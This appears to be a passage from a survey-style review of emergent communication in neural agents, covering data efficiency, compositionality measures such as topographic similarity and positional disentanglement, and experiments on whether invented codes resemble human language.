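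The best argument for simulated emergence is that the agents start without a language, whereas an LLM has already learned a compositional one. *Math Takes Two* (Cooper and Cooper, 2026) applies the same reasoning to numbers. In this benchmark, a sender sees a picture of objects, alone or in rows and columns, and describes it using up to eight characters from an eight-character alphabet. The receiver has to pick the right picture from four. The test includes unfamiliar objects and larger numbers, so a code that expresses number has an advantage. Cooper and Cooper exclude any model already trained on human language or mathematics, since it would already have learned the number system.

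The best model, a network that learned to rebuild images from strings of symbols, scored 72 percent on the test, while ten pairs of people averaged 87 percent. When both the object and the number were new, the same model scored 38 percent and people 69 percent. But the people already knew how to count, they could take notes, and the characters included digits and a plus sign, which Cooper and Cooper chose to help them. Because of these advantages, the gap doesn't measure how much better people are at inventing mathematics, though the benchmark is still a reasonable way to find out what networks can invent.

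The argument about prior exposure therefore justifies studying where linguistic structure comes from. It does not support the original engineering argument, because someone building a machine to use compositional language has no reason to withhold examples of it.

### How much data a learner needs

People learn language from far less data than LLMs do, which is often taken as a sign that models learn the wrong way. BabyLM, a competition for training language models on small amounts of text, sets an upper limit of 100 million words, roughly what a child might encounter by early adolescence. Bailey and colleagues cite LLMs as using 10,000 to 100,000 times more data than people, which would be one trillion to ten trillion words.

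The gap is good evidence that LLMs do not learn as children do, but weaker evidence that a lack of interaction is the reason. Children also see and touch the things people talk about, and Bailey and colleagues mention the idea that evolution has equipped us with assumptions, such as that the world contains objects. Any of these could explain part of the gap.

The University of Namur's *to a new generation of linguistic models*, a press text about research by Katrien Beuls and Paul Van Eecke, says that models that learn through situated interaction use data and energy more efficiently. A fair test would compare two systems of similar ability, one trained on text and the other through interaction. Emergent-language agents cannot be used for this test because they are far less capable than LLMs.

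The agents also learn slowly by human standards. Lazaridou and colleagues' agents played 1.6 million one-symbol games to arrive at a code that sometimes used only two symbols. Agents in *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication* (2026) did better by taking turns at sending and receiving, imitating successful messages and learning after every game. Ten of them needed about 500,000 interactions to reach 95 percent success at picking out photographs of faces. When half the agents only sent and half only received, they needed 20 million.

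Inventing a code is harder than learning an existing one. In a simpler game about colors, a newcomer to an established population learned to understand its code in 5,000 to 10,000 interactions on average, and in fewer when the agents had been trained to imitate each other most strongly. That is still a lot of practice for a vocabulary of single symbols, given that children learn many words from a handful of examples each. How much data LLMs need is a reason to look for better ways of learning, but these experiments provide little evidence that emergent language is one of them.

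### Reasoning and coordination without a human-like language

Nobody has built a generally capable AI that interacts without a human-like language. Such a system would disprove the claim that a generally capable AI must interact through one. Some systems reason or coordinate by other means, but they either perform narrow tasks or learned from human text first.

Reasoning in continuous vectors is the most direct challenge to the idea that a machine has to think in words. Like all neural networks, an LLM computes with vectors, which are lists of numbers, and it already does a great deal of this computation between one word and the next. But when it reasons step by step, it normally has to turn its final vector into a token, add that token to the text and continue from there. In 2024, Hao and colleagues described an alternative in which the model feeds that vector straight back in as its next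 input. During training, these vectors gradually replace the written reasoning steps, and the model returns to words for the answer.

Such a model doesn't need words for every intermediate step. But it began as a language model and learned from examples of reasoning in words, so it isn't evidence that a machine could acquire the same abilities without language. It still takes questions and gives answers in words. The method is therefore much more relevant to Fodor's idea of a language of thought than to the need for an interface.

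Capone's networks are a cleaner case in one respect, because the main experiments used no model trained on text. With a channel that carried continuous numbers instead of symbols, the networks solved 19.2 percent of the new transformations. With eight discrete symbols, they solved 19.1 percent when the receiver's error could pass back to the sender, and 15.8 percent when the sender learned from reward alone. Networks can evidently pass on a rule without anything like English. Discrete symbols did not improve performance in this task, and reduced it only a little. The networks solved fewer than one in five of the hardest cases, which is far from general ability.

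Zhang (2026), in *The Efficiency Attenuation Phenomenon*, draws a stronger conclusion. Zhang starts from a thought experiment in which two AI systems develop an efficient private code and then have to switch to a language people can understand. If they perform worse after the switch, Zhang argues, their thinking probably did not have a language-like format, because if it had, putting it into such a language would barely affect their performance.

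In the experiment, two agents start in fixed corners of a five-by-five grid and have to meet at a randomly placed treasure. Each sees its own position and the treasure but not its partner, and sends one of four symbols at every step. One group of agents learned which symbol to send, while the other used a fixed rule in which the symbol gave the treasure's direction from the sender. After 500 rounds of training, agents with the learned code took an average of 28.7 steps to meet, and agents with the fixed rule took 43.2, or 50.5 percent more.

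The task is a poor test because it needs no communication. Both agents can see the treasure, and both can stay in place. If each walks straight to the treasure and waits, they meet within eight steps, even from the farthest corner, without exchanging anything. Both groups did far worse than this, so their scores mostly reflect how badly they had learned to walk to the treasure. A group without messages would have made the problem obvious, but Zhang did not include one.

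The comparison doesn't match the thought experiment either. Zhang trained the two groups separately, so no agent had to translate from a private code into an imposed one, and the result cannot show what an agent loses by translating. Both codes also consisted of four discrete symbols, and the "human-like" one had no grammar or combinations. Zhang reports that the learned code reached an entropy of 2.6 bits per symbol, which is impossible because four symbols can carry at most log₂ 4 = 2 bits. The experiment may show that a learned signal can interfere less with training than a fixed one, but it supports no conclusion about the format of thought.

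A better reason to look beyond human language is that some machines need to describe things for which people have no words. Researchers in Brussels and Namur have tested this on 37 datasets, in a study published in *Computational Linguistics*. The data included the chemical properties of wines, NASA's records of planets around other stars, and images of birds and faces, according to 张 (2026), *没有人类教授语言，没有预设交流规则，AI智能体可自发形成一套词汇体系*, a report in the Chinese newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*. The agents started without a vocabulary. They invented words, adjusted the concept attached to each word, and revised their usage according to whether their partner had understood. After many exchanges between pairs, the whole population shared a vocabulary. Botoko Ekila, Nevens and colleagues (2024), at the same two universities, had already described a method of this kind in *Decentralised Emergence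 of Robust and Adaptive Linguistic Conventions*.

Such a vocabulary might well be more useful than English to a robot with a laser scanner and another with sonar, and even two sensors of the same type may give slightly different readings. The study therefore supports Baroni's case for letting machines develop their own means of coordination. The words need not be opaque to people, who can trace each word's prototype, a typical example of its concept, back to the sensor readings. This readability comes from the way the researchers designed the agents' concepts, so other invented codes may not have it.

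But naming things is only a small part of what people do with language, and agents can succeed at it without sharing a vocabulary. In *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication*, populations in which half the agents only sent messages and half only received them identified the right face in about 89 percent of tests, although two senders chose the same symbol for the same scene only 14 percent of the time. The receivers had learned each sender's private code. Agents that took both roles agreed much more often, but their symbols still did not correspond neatly to human words. One symbol went with smiling, young, blond faces, and another with older, gray-haired men. Every message was a single symbol, so the agents could not say "young" and "blond" separately or combine them with anything else.

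## Tests for compositionality in invented languages

Tests for compositionality need messages of at least two symbols. The smallest useful case has two colors, two shapes, and two-letter messages made from a and b. That makes four objects and four messages. The agents win the game every time if they share a code that gives each object its own message, and there are 4! = 24 such codes.

In eight of the 24 codes, each letter position encodes one attribute. The sender can put color first or second, use a for red or blue, and use a for circle or square, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 codes. One of them uses aa for a red circle, ab for a red square, ba for a blue circle, and bb for a blue square.

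The other 16 codes mix the attributes. Suppose the sender swaps the two blue messages, so that a blue circle is bb and a blue square is ba. The first letter still gives the color, but the meaning of the second letter now depends on the first, so b means "square" after an a and "circle" after a b. In all 16 codes, one letter gives one attribute and the other letter has meaning only in combination with it.

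Larger games have far more mixed codes. With four values per attribute and four letters, there are 16 objects and 16 messages, so there are 16! possible codes, about 2.1 × 10¹³. Only 2 × 4! × 4! = 1,152 of them, about one in 18 billion, give each attribute its own position. Training does not pick codes at random, and the way networks learn may make some codes more likely. But all of these codes earn the full reward, so the reward alone does not favor those that give each attribute its own position.

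### Topographic similarity

To calculate topographic similarity, researchers take every pair of inputs and correlate the distance between the two meanings with the distance between the two messages:

topsim = corr( rank d(xᵢ, xⱼ), rank δ(mᵢ, mⱼ) ), over all pairs i < j

Here xᵢ is an input and mᵢ the message for it. The distance d between meanings is often the number of attributes that differ. The distance δ between messages is usually the edit distance, the smallest number of symbols one has to insert, delete or replace to turn one message into the other. Using ranks makes this a Spearman correlation, which depends only on the order of the distances. These are the six pairs for the two codes above:

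| Pair of objects | Distance in meaning | Distance in the compositional code | Distance in the mixed code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red circle, red square | 1 | 1 (aa, ab) | 1 (aa, ab) |
| Red circle, blue circle | 1 | 1 (aa, ba) | 2 (aa, bb) |
| Red circle, blue square | 2 | 2 (aa, bb) | 1 (aa, ba) |
| Red square, blue circle | 2 | 2 (ab, ba) | 1 (ab, bb) |
| Red square, blue square | 1 | 1 (ab, bb) | 2 (ab, ba) |
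| Blue circle, blue square | 1 | 1 (ba, bb) | 1 (bb, ba) |

For the compositional code, the distances match in every row, so the correlation is 1. For the mixed code, the objects that differ most have messages that differ in only one letter, and the correlation is −0.5. Of the 24 codes, the eight compositional ones score 1 and the other 16 score −0.5.

The idea comes from Brighton and Kirby's 2006 work on the evolution of human language. Lazaridou, Hermann and colleagues turned it into a measure for deep-learning agents in *Emergence of Linguistic Communication from Referential Games with Symbolic and Pixel Input* (2018). The measure has become one of the two standard tests. Of the 35 studies whose methods Bailey and colleagues tabulate, 26 used it and 26 tested generalization.

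The score depends on which attributes the researcher starts with. The mixed code above scores −0.5 if the attributes are color and shape. It scores 1 if they are color and membership of the group "red circle or blue square", because its second letter marks exactly that group. A network could sort objects that way, although no person would.

This matters most when agents see images. Lazaridou, Hermann and colleagues compared agents that received ready-made lists of attributes with agents that received pixels, and the agents given attributes developed codes with higher topographic similarity. One explanation is that learning from pixels is harder. Another, which Bailey and colleagues raise, is that the agents found workable features in the images that differed from the researchers' own. A low score on images could therefore mean that the code has no parts, or that its parts stand for features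 the researchers didn't list.

### Positional and bag-of-symbols disentanglement

Topographic similarity gives no information about how a code combines its parts. Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2020), in *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages*, therefore defined two narrower measures. Positional disentanglement is high if each position in the message carries information about only one attribute:

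posdis = (1/L) Σⱼ [ I(sⱼ; a₁) − I(sⱼ; a₂) ] / H(sⱼ)

L is the length of the message, and sⱼ is the symbol in position j. The entropy H(sⱼ) is the uncertainty about that symbol in bits, and the mutual information I(sⱼ; a) is how much knowing the attribute a reduces that uncertainty. For each position, a₁ is the attribute that shares the most information with the symbol, and a₂ is the attribute that shares the second most.

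In the compositional code, each letter carries one bit about one attribute and nothing about the other, so the score is 1. In the mixed code, the first letter also scores 1, but the second letter on its own carries no information about color or shape, so it scores 0 and the average is 0.5.

Bag-of-symbols disentanglement uses the same formula but replaces the symbol in each position with the number of times each symbol occurs in the message, and averages over the vocabulary instead of the positions. It suits codes in which a symbol means the same thing wherever it stands, as "cats and dogs" means the same as "dogs and cats". For the 24 small codes, the three measures come out as follows:

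| Measure | The 8 compositional codes | The other 16 codes |
|---|---|---|
| Topographic similarity | 1 | −0.5 |
| Positional disentanglement | 1 | 0.5 |
| Bag-of-symbols disentanglement | 0 | 0.33 |

The last row puts the codes in the wrong order. In the compositional code, the number of a's in a message is equally informative about color and shape, so the difference is zero. In the mixed code, a message with exactly one a always means a square, so counting letters happens to reveal the shape. The order is wrong because these codes use the same letters for both attributes. English does this too, as in Bailey and colleagues' example "orange orange", where the first word gives the color and the second the fruit.

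Chaabouni and colleagues built three miniature languages by hand to show how measures of compositionality can disagree. Two of them had the same topographic similarity (0.75), but one scored 0.79 for positional disentanglement and 0.13 for bag-of-symbols disentanglement, while the other scored 0.43 and 1. The measures also agreed poorly on languages invented by trained agents, where topographic similarity had a correlation of only 0.08 with positional disentanglement and 0.38 with bag-of-symbols disentanglement. One emergent language may therefore be "more compositional" than another by one measure but not by a different one.

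### Synonyms, free word order and other things the measures miss

According to Bailey and colleagues, Conklin and Smith argued in 2023 that human languages would do badly on these tests because they are full of variation. Suppose a code uses a for red, b for blue, c for circle and d for square, with the two letters of a message in either order. The messages ac and ca both mean "red circle", yet the edit distance between them is 2, the same as between ac and bd, which means "blue square". Free word order lowers topographic similarity and positional disentanglement even though anyone who knows the four words can understand every message. Only the bag-of-symbols measure still gives this code a perfect score.

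Synonyms lower all three scores. If a sender with two-symbol messages always puts color first and shape second, but alternates at random between two words for red, positional disentanglement falls from 1 to 0.83, even though the messages are just as clear. Homonyms such as "bank" cause the opposite problem, because messages with the same form have different meanings. Negation is also a problem, since a single word, "not", can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

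Conklin and Smith proposed measuring the variation directly, with separate scores for synonymy, homonymy, freedom of word order and entanglement. *Shaping Shared Languages* (2025) reports the first three alongside topographic similarity, because a low similarity score could simply reflect variation. But *A Compressive-Expressive Communication Framework for Compositional Representations* (2025) tried all four and found them too narrow. The scores work best if each attribute value has one symbol in one position, which is a poor fit when there are vastly more possible messages than things to describe.

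Jacob Andreas introduced a more general method, tree reconstruction error, in 2019. A program searches for the explicitly compositional rule that best reproduces the agents' messages, and the remaining error is the score. In 2020, Korbak and colleagues tested several measures on languages they had constructed, and only this one identified every compositional language on its own. But it requires researchers to know how the parts of each meaning fit together, for instance that the ball is on the table and not the table on the ball, and they usually don't know this for photographs.

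Even a perfect score shows only modest compositionality by human standards. In most of these games, a meaning is just a collection of properties, such as red and circular, and combining two symbols means adding one property to another. This cannot distinguish "John loves Mary" from "Mary loves John". Bailey and colleagues cite a 2020 result by Steinert-Threlkeld that in simple referential games with fixed-length messages, the best strategy produces only this additive, "trivial" kind of compositionality.

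### Codes that agents have invented

Some of the clearest examples of separate words come from an experiment that penalized large vocabularies. In *Emergence of Grounded Compositional Language in Multi-Agent Populations*, Mordatch and Abbeel (2017) placed agents in a simulated two-dimensional world with colored landmarks. Each agent had a private goal, such as getting the blue agent to go to the red landmark. At every step it could utter one of 20 symbols, which all agents heard. The agents could not see each other, and each saw the world from its own randomly rotated viewpoint, which ruled out words such as "left".

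For every symbol an agent uttered, the training program added log[nₖ/(α + n − 1)] to the reward, where nₖ is the number of earlier uses of that symbol, n the number of uses of all symbols, and α a constant. This number is negative, so each symbol lowered the reward, by about 0.7 if it accounted for half of all uses and by about 4.6 if it accounted for 1 percent. The agents therefore did better by reusing a few common symbols than by using a different one for each situation. With three agents, three actions and three landmarks, nine words are enough to express all 27 possible instructions.

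The agents developed separate symbols for actions, landmark colors and other agents. They could use the symbols in any order, but usually put the action first because the listener could then start moving before it heard the destination. When there was only one landmark, they had no word for it. Communication raised their average test score from −0.92 to −0.39, where 0 is best.

This is good evidence that agents can invent a vocabulary of reusable parts, although Mordatch and Abbeel identified the symbols by inspection and reported none of the measures above. It is weaker evidence that a need to communicate produces such a vocabulary. There were few enough goals for a holistic code to cover, and they credit the structure partly to the vocabulary penalty and partly to training on many situations at once.

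Havrylov and Titov used no such penalty and found a different kind of structure. To interpret their agents' messages, they picked a random photograph and looked for others whose messages began with the same one, two or three symbols. Messages that began with 5747 went with pictures of animals, and those that began with 5747 5747 7125 went with a particular type of bear. Lazaridou and Baroni give a similar example from the same language. The message for pizza was 5261 2250 5211, in which the first symbol narrows the topic to food, the second to baked food and the third to pizza.

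This is a prefix code, which works like a postal code, where each digit divides the area picked out by the digits before it. When symbol 5747 stood in the third position, the pictures had nothing obvious in common. The code is systematic, and Havrylov and Titov suggest that it may help the sender describe unfamiliar images. But its later symbols have no meaning without the earlier ones, whereas "brown" means much the same in "brown bear" and "brown bread". Havrylov and Titov point out that natural language achieves compositionality by other principles. They also inspected only a small sample of pictures, so the patterns they noticed may not hold for the rest.

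*Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation* (Vanderplaetse, Siebert and Dupont, 2026) automates some of this inspection. Its program gathers all the messages for images that share a property, such as containing a cross, and looks for positions where every message has the same symbol. It then discards positions that are constant throughout the whole language, because these distinguish nothing. The remaining patterns are candidate rules linking symbols to properties. This method is more systematic than looking at examples, but it can miss variation. If a sender used two symbols interchangeably for "cross", the program would find no constant position. In tests on one dataset, the researchers also removed any message that made up less than 15 percent of a sender's messages for the same combination of properties.

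In *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog* (2017), Kottur, Moura and colleagues showed how hard it can be to get a code with one symbol per attribute value. Their agents exchanged several messages about objects with attributes such as color and shape. According to Lazaridou and Baroni, distinct symbols for single attributes and values appeared only when the researchers greatly limited the number of symbols and also removed one agent's memory. With many symbols, an agent can use a separate one for each combination of values, and with memory, it can let a symbol's meaning depend on earlier messages.

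The result fits the counting argument, since agents with no reason to prefer a compositional code seldom found one. However, Chaabouni and colleagues object that Kottur and colleagues gave their agents very few different objects to talk about. Agents can then memorize a message for each object, so a failure to generalize may result from having so few objects rather than from a limitation of the networks.

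### Generalization without compositionality

Researchers usually want a compositional code because its users can describe new combinations, such as a blue banana. Chaabouni and colleagues tested whether emergent languages must be compositional to allow this. In their reconstruction game, the sender described inputs with two to four attributes, each with 4 to 100 possible values. They trained agents on 90 percent of the combinations and tested them on the rest. They ran each setting from ten random starting points and kept only the runs that exceeded 99.9 percent training accuracy.

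Agents generalized well if the world was large enough. With two attributes of ten values each, they failed on every new combination, but with 100 values each they were nearly perfect. Having more examples helped, and so did seeing each value in many different combinations. When Chaabouni and colleagues kept the number of examples at 10,000 but drew them from larger and larger worlds, so that each value appeared with a smaller share of the others, accuracy on new combinations fell from 92.7 to 66.7 and then 22.8 percent.

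The languages that generalized were not more compositional than the others. Accuracy on new combinations correlated significantly with at least one of the three measures of compositionality in only 4 of 141 settings. In one setting with many successful runs, languages with more than 98 percent accuracy ranged from 0.02 to 0.72 in positional disentanglement and from 0.11 to 0.64 in topographic similarity.

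One of the tidier languages used three positions to describe two attributes and scored 0.70 for positional disentanglement. When the researchers kept only the third symbol and replaced the others with symbols from other messages, the receiver got the first attribute right 89 percent of the time. With only the second symbol kept, it got the second attribute right 68 percent of the time. The first symbol was nearly useless alone but resolved cases that the other two left ambiguous, much as if one word meant "either crimson or navy" and another word, used mainly for something else, indicated which.

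Other languages were much harder to read. In one that scored only 0.05, no single symbol let the receiver recover either attribute more than 8 percent of the time. Yet its agents described over 99 percent of new combinations correctly.

Based on Conklin and Smith's argument, such a language might be compositional in a way that the measures miss. The two most obvious explanations, free word order and synonyms in fixed positions, don't work for this example. If word order were free, shuffling the symbols within each message would barely affect accuracy, but it reduced accuracy to 2 percent for one attribute and 4 percent for the other. If the language had synonyms in fixed positions, a single position would be enough to identify an attribute, but no position was. This is only one language, though, and it must have some more complicated regularity, because otherwise the receiver could not have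 understood new messages.

Kharitonov and Baroni (2020), in *Emergent Language Generalization and Acquisition Speed are not tied to Compositionality*, give a simple example of a regular code that is hard to read. The input is a pair of numbers i₁ and i₂, each with 31 possible values. The message consists of their difference and their sum:

m₁ = (i₁ − i₂) mod 31, m₂ = (i₁ + i₂) mod 31

"Mod 31" means that the count starts again after 31 values, as a clock does after 12 hours. The input (5, 3) becomes (2, 8), and (5, 4) becomes (1, 9), so changing one number changes both symbols. A receiver that has learned the rule can decode any pair, including new ones, although neither symbol alone gives any information about either number.

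This code is compositional by the textbook definition, since a rule determines the meaning from the parts. Kharitonov and Baroni conclude that this definition is too general to be useful here. They propose "naïve compositionality", which requires each symbol to refer to one element of the input regardless of the symbols around it. Chaabouni and colleagues therefore found that generalization does not require naïve compositionality. Their finding does not imply that agents can generalize from a code with no system at all.

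A high score for positional disentanglement predicted generalization better than a high score on the other two measures. Of the languages that scored above 0.5 for positional disentanglement, 90 percent reached more than 80 percent accuracy on new combinations. The figure was 50 percent for the bag-of-symbols measure and 11 percent for topographic similarity. Chaabouni and colleagues conclude that a code in which each position carries its own part of the meaning is sufficient for generalization, though one in ten such languages did not reach that accuracy.

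Other researchers have found a closer connection. Bailey and colleagues report that in simple referential games Auersperger and Pecina studied in 2022, agents did well on new combinations only if their languages scored high for both positional disentanglement and topographic similarity. Whether agents need a readable code to handle new combinations therefore seems to depend on the game and the networks.

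### Whether compositional codes are easier to learn

Compositionality might also be useful because it makes a language easier for newcomers to learn. Chaabouni and colleagues took senders from successful games, fixed their languages and trained new receivers on them. In the main setting, the correlation between positional disentanglement and speed of learning was 0.87 for receivers of the original design, 0.71 for a smaller network and 0.35 for a network of a different type. The new receivers also understood new combinations better when the language was more compositional, with correlations of 0.80, 0.55 and 0.50 in the same order.

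Chaabouni and colleagues suggest that a compositional language might arise by chance and then spread because it is easy to learn. This reverses the usual account in iterated learning research, where passing a language on makes it compositional. The two processes could well reinforce each other.

Kharitonov and Baroni questioned whether the advantage is general. They removed the invention step and wrote two codes by hand. One transmitted the two numbers as they were, and the other used the sum-and-difference rule. New receivers then had to learn one of three tasks from each code. With one standard type of receiver, these were the average numbers of passes through the training data before the receiver made no mistakes, and its accuracy on new pairs:

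| What the receiver had to produce | Compositional code | Sum-and-difference code |
|---|---|---|
| The two original numbers | 5.3 passes, 97% | 20.1 passes, 8% |
| Their difference and sum | 20.1 passes, 6% | 5.5 passes, 97% |
| Two other combinations of the numbers | 30.0 passes, 0% | 26.6 passes, 0% |

The first two rows show opposite results. A code was easy to learn if its symbols matched what the receiver had to produce, and hard otherwise. Kharitonov and Baroni conclude that compositionality has no special value apart from a task, and that researchers should perhaps aim directly for fast learning and good generalization instead.

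The second row is a weak objection to compositional language in practice, because few people need to know the sum of an object's color and shape. The compositional code was far better for the ordinary task of recovering what the sender saw. The sum-and-difference code could even be called the compositional one when the receiver needs the sum and difference.

Their second experiment is harder to dismiss. The sender transmitted the position of a point inside a circle, using either its ordinary coordinates or its coordinates on a grid rotated by 45 degrees. The receiver always had to give the ordinary coordinates. Each symbol in the rotated code depended on both ordinary coordinates, yet receivers learned the two codes equally fast and well. Undoing a rotation requires only multiplying and adding inputs, which networks do anyway, so this kind of mixing adds almost no difficulty, whereas arithmetic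 that wraps around at 31 is much less natural for them.

This may also explain why the agents in the first study could generalize with tangled codes while receivers of the sum-and-difference code could not. Agents that invent a code together can settle on one that is tangled in a way their own networks can easily decode, but a newcomer has to learn whatever code they chose. If so, compositionality is most valuable when the learners of a code differ from its inventors, as people differ greatly from neural networks.

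### How compositional a human-like code should be

In his 2020 talk, Baroni argued that human language is only partly compositional. As an example, he noted that an internet search for "blue banana" first turned up a name for the band of cities that runs from northern England to northern Italy. The linguist Roger Levy replied that the region got this name because it looks like a blue banana on a map, so the example shows people building on compositional meaning. He added that truly opaque expressions such as "kick the bucket" are rare. Baroni granted much of this and offered a better example. People say "banana" rather than "yellow, curved, tube-shaped fruit" because it is worth having a short name for something they mention often.

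A perfect score for compositionality would not make a code human-like, and neither does a low score if the code's irregularities are unlike those in human languages. Baroni said that the ambiguity in the agents' codes did not resemble human ambiguity. Typically, two symbols each had two possible values, and the intended value was the one they shared. English speakers use context to interpret an ambiguous word like "bank", but they don't usually have to combine two ambiguous words to work out an object's color.

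The cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum suggested at the same talk that compositionality may be more useful to human learners than to networks that learn by many small adjustments. Children can learn a word from a single example and work out what a speaker probably meant, and both abilities are more useful if the word keeps its meaning in new sentences. Tenenbaum proposed repeating the simulations with agents that reason about probable meanings, to see whether compositional codes then emerge without being forced.

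### The 2026 survey's recommendation

Bailey and colleagues accept that compositionality may be unnecessary for generalization, but they still treat it as a goal. They recommend that researchers concentrate on two tests, topographic similarity and success on new combinations, mainly because nearly all the other measures require a complete list of the attributes in each input. Researchers will not have such a list as experiments move to more realistic images.

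In the earlier results, topographic similarity was the measure least informative about generalization. Bailey and colleagues also cite two later studies with photographs, from 2021 and 2022, in which the two were poorly correlated. Although this makes half of the recommendation look odd, it is also a reason to report both. Generalization shows that sender and receiver share a system, and topographic similarity shows whether the sender's messages reflect the structure that researchers expected. A language with good generalization and low topographic similarity probably works but is hard for people to read.

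For photographs, topographic similarity still needs a measure of distance between meanings. Researchers have taken these distances from a separately trained vision network or from the agents' own internal representations, which Bailey and colleagues prefer. Using the agents' representations avoids penalizing them for noticing features that people would not list, but a high score then no longer shows that the code is organized around human concepts.

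Bailey and colleagues want to extend topographic similarity into a family of measures that compare messages in different ways, to deal with synonyms and free word order. One candidate, Jaccard similarity, compares the sets of symbols in two messages and ignores their order. It would give a perfect score to the code in which ac and ca both mean "red circle". But it would give a score of 0 to the compositional code with aa, ab, ba and bb, because it treats ab and ba as identical although they stand for objects with nothing in common. No single distance suits both codes, and a researcher who tries several and reports the best will sometimes find structure that isn't there. Researchers can guard against this by choosing the distance before looking at the language, or by comparing the result with the scores of randomly scrambled codes under the same set of measures.

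## Comparisons with the meanings, statistics and grammar of natural language

Compositionality scores compare messages with a list of attributes that a researcher wrote down. A code could score well and still differ from every human language in its word meanings, word lengths or grammar. Researchers have tested each of these separately, beginning with whether an invented symbol has a meaning anything like a word's.

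### Whether the symbols stand for concepts

In the one-symbol image game of Lazaridou and colleagues, each of the 463 everyday concepts belonged to one of 20 categories, such as mammals or weapons. If the symbols worked like words, the sender would tend to use one symbol for bayonets and guns and another for cows. To test this, the researchers grouped the concepts by the symbol the sender used most often for each. They then measured the purity of the groups, the share of concepts that belong to the most common category in their group. For example, a group of six mammals and four weapons has a purity of 60 percent.

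The result depended on the sender's design. One sender compared the two pictures feature by feature. Its best version used 58 of 100 symbols and reached a purity of 46 percent, compared with 19 percent if the same symbols were assigned at random. A more general network used only two symbols and reached about 20 percent. Two symbols can't separate 20 categories, but its purity was still about 15 points above chance. The two-symbol senders seemed to distinguish, roughly, living from non-living things, which is also a basic distinction in human thought.

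Agents that see the same two pictures can coordinate on any detail. Lazaridou and colleagues therefore tried a second version in which the sender and receiver saw different pictures of the same two concepts. For example, the sender might see a Chihuahua and the receiver a Boston terrier. Purity rose by four to seven points in the four designs tested in both versions, and they took this as a sign of more general meanings. But the purity expected by chance rose too, and relative to chance, the second version did better in only one of the four designs.

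Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018), in *How agents see things*, rebuilt both versions and measured how similar each pair of pictures was in the internal representations of the sender, the receiver and the vision network that supplied the agents' input. When agents succeeded at the same-picture game, the sender's similarities had a correlation of 0.98 with the receiver's but only 0.33 with the vision network's. The agents had come to represent the pictures in the same odd way. Two photographs of avocados, for example, had a similarity of 0.82 in the vision network but −0.27 in the sender, while a cabin in a field and a telephone had a similarity of 0.02 in the vision network but 0.94 in the sender.

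The sender's internal representations of pictures of the same concept became less alike. They should have become more alike if the agents had stopped noticing differences within a concept, which might have happened because the game never required them to tell one dog from another.

Bouchacourt and Baroni then replaced the input for each picture with a list of random numbers, giving both agents the same two lists. These were the success rates, where guessing would give 50 percent:

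| Training | Same pictures | Different pictures | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same pictures | 100% | 72% | 95% |
| Different pictures | 98% | 83% | 87% |

Agents trained on different pictures did better when given noise than when playing the game they had learned. The noise contained no dogs or cars, so the agents must have been comparing the numbers themselves. When the researchers swapped which list of numbers was the target, the sender's preferred symbol changed for more than 99 percent of pairs. A symbol therefore seems to have meant something like "the one with more of this", and it could apply to almost anything, depending on the other item.

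The test undermines the purity results as evidence for concepts. A numerical difference between pictures may correlate with a category, for instance because photographers often take pictures of animals outdoors. A sender that tracks this difference will group animals together without any concept of an animal. Bouchacourt and Baroni go further and conclude that the agents had extracted no concept-level information at all, which is a little too strong for the different-picture game. The receiver there never saw the sender's pictures, so its success rate of 83 percent had to depend on something that different pictures of the same concept share, even if it was only a typical background. That game was also hard to learn, and only 19 of 100 runs succeeded, compared with 96 of 100 in the same-picture game.

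### Games that call for general meanings

To encourage words for kinds of things, Mu and Goodman (2021), in *Emergent Communication of Generalizations*, made each message cover a whole set of objects. The sender might see ten different red triangles among ten other shapes, and the receiver had to find all ten triangles. In a harder version, the concept game, the sender and receiver saw different examples. These games can also involve concepts that a single target cannot convey. A message about one blue circle might mean "blue" or "blue circle", and one object can't show that the concept is "red or blue".

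The messages became much more consistent. In the ordinary game, a sender described different red triangles with many different messages, but in the concept game it nearly always sent a *d* followed by four *e*'s. Mu and Goodman measured how well messages matched concepts on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is a perfect match. For drawings of shapes, the score was 0.04 in the ordinary game, 0.59 when both agents saw the same set and 0.66 in the concept game. For photographs of birds, where the concepts were species, the score rose less, from 0.05 in the ordinary game to 0.17 when both agents saw the same set and 0.26 in the concept game.

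Accuracy, however, was higher in the ordinary game. With new shape concepts, agents were right 98 percent of the time in that game and 75 percent in the concept game, where guessing would give 50 percent. Part of this gap arises because the concept game is harder. When Mu and Goodman had agents play the other game without further training, agents from the ordinary game scored 50 percent on the concept game, while agents from the concept game scored 83 percent on the ordinary one. The general meanings learned in the concept game could therefore be used in the ordinary game, but the specific meanings learned in the ordinary game did not transfer to the concept game.

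Mu and Goodman also asked whether the new languages had anything like the English word "and". They trained a separate network to predict the message for a combination, such as "yellow and triangle", from the messages for its parts. On concepts the network had not seen, receivers in the concept game were right 70 percent of the time with its predicted messages, 84 percent with the sender's real messages and 56 percent with the sender's message for the most similar concept. The languages therefore had some regular way of combining meanings, though not an easily readable one. In one language, the message for "yellow and triangle" joined symbols from the messages for "yellow" and "triangle", but the message for "green and triangle" used symbols only from the message for "green".

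### Frequent messages and their length

In human languages, the words people use most often tend to be short. This is Zipf's law of abbreviation, and according to *Compression and the origins of Zipf's law of abbreviation* (2015), researchers have found it in every language they have checked. The pattern saves effort. If one of two words accounts for three quarters of all uses, the average length is four letters when that word has two letters and the other has ten, but eight when the lengths are swapped.

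Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2019), in *Anti-efficient encoding in emergent communication*, tested whether agents discover this economy. Their reconstruction game had 1,000 inputs with no internal structure, so each was like a separate word to be named. The input with frequency rank r came up with probability

p(r) = (1/r) / (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/1000)

which makes the most common input appear 13 percent of the time and the rarest a thousand times less often. Word frequencies in human languages follow a similar curve. In the setting closest to human languages, messages could have up to 30 symbols from an alphabet of 40, including a symbol that ends the message. An ideal code would use the end symbol alone for the most common input, two-symbol messages for the next 39 and three-symbol messages for the other 960. Its average length, weighted by frequency, would be 2.29 symbols.

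The agents' average message length was 29.40. Nearly all their messages were close to the maximum length, and the most frequent inputs had the longest ones. Chaabouni and colleagues randomly reassigned the same lengths to the inputs 100,000 times and found that the agents' average was significantly longer than expected by chance. They cite a large survey of human and animal communication that found no system in which more frequent signals were significantly longer.

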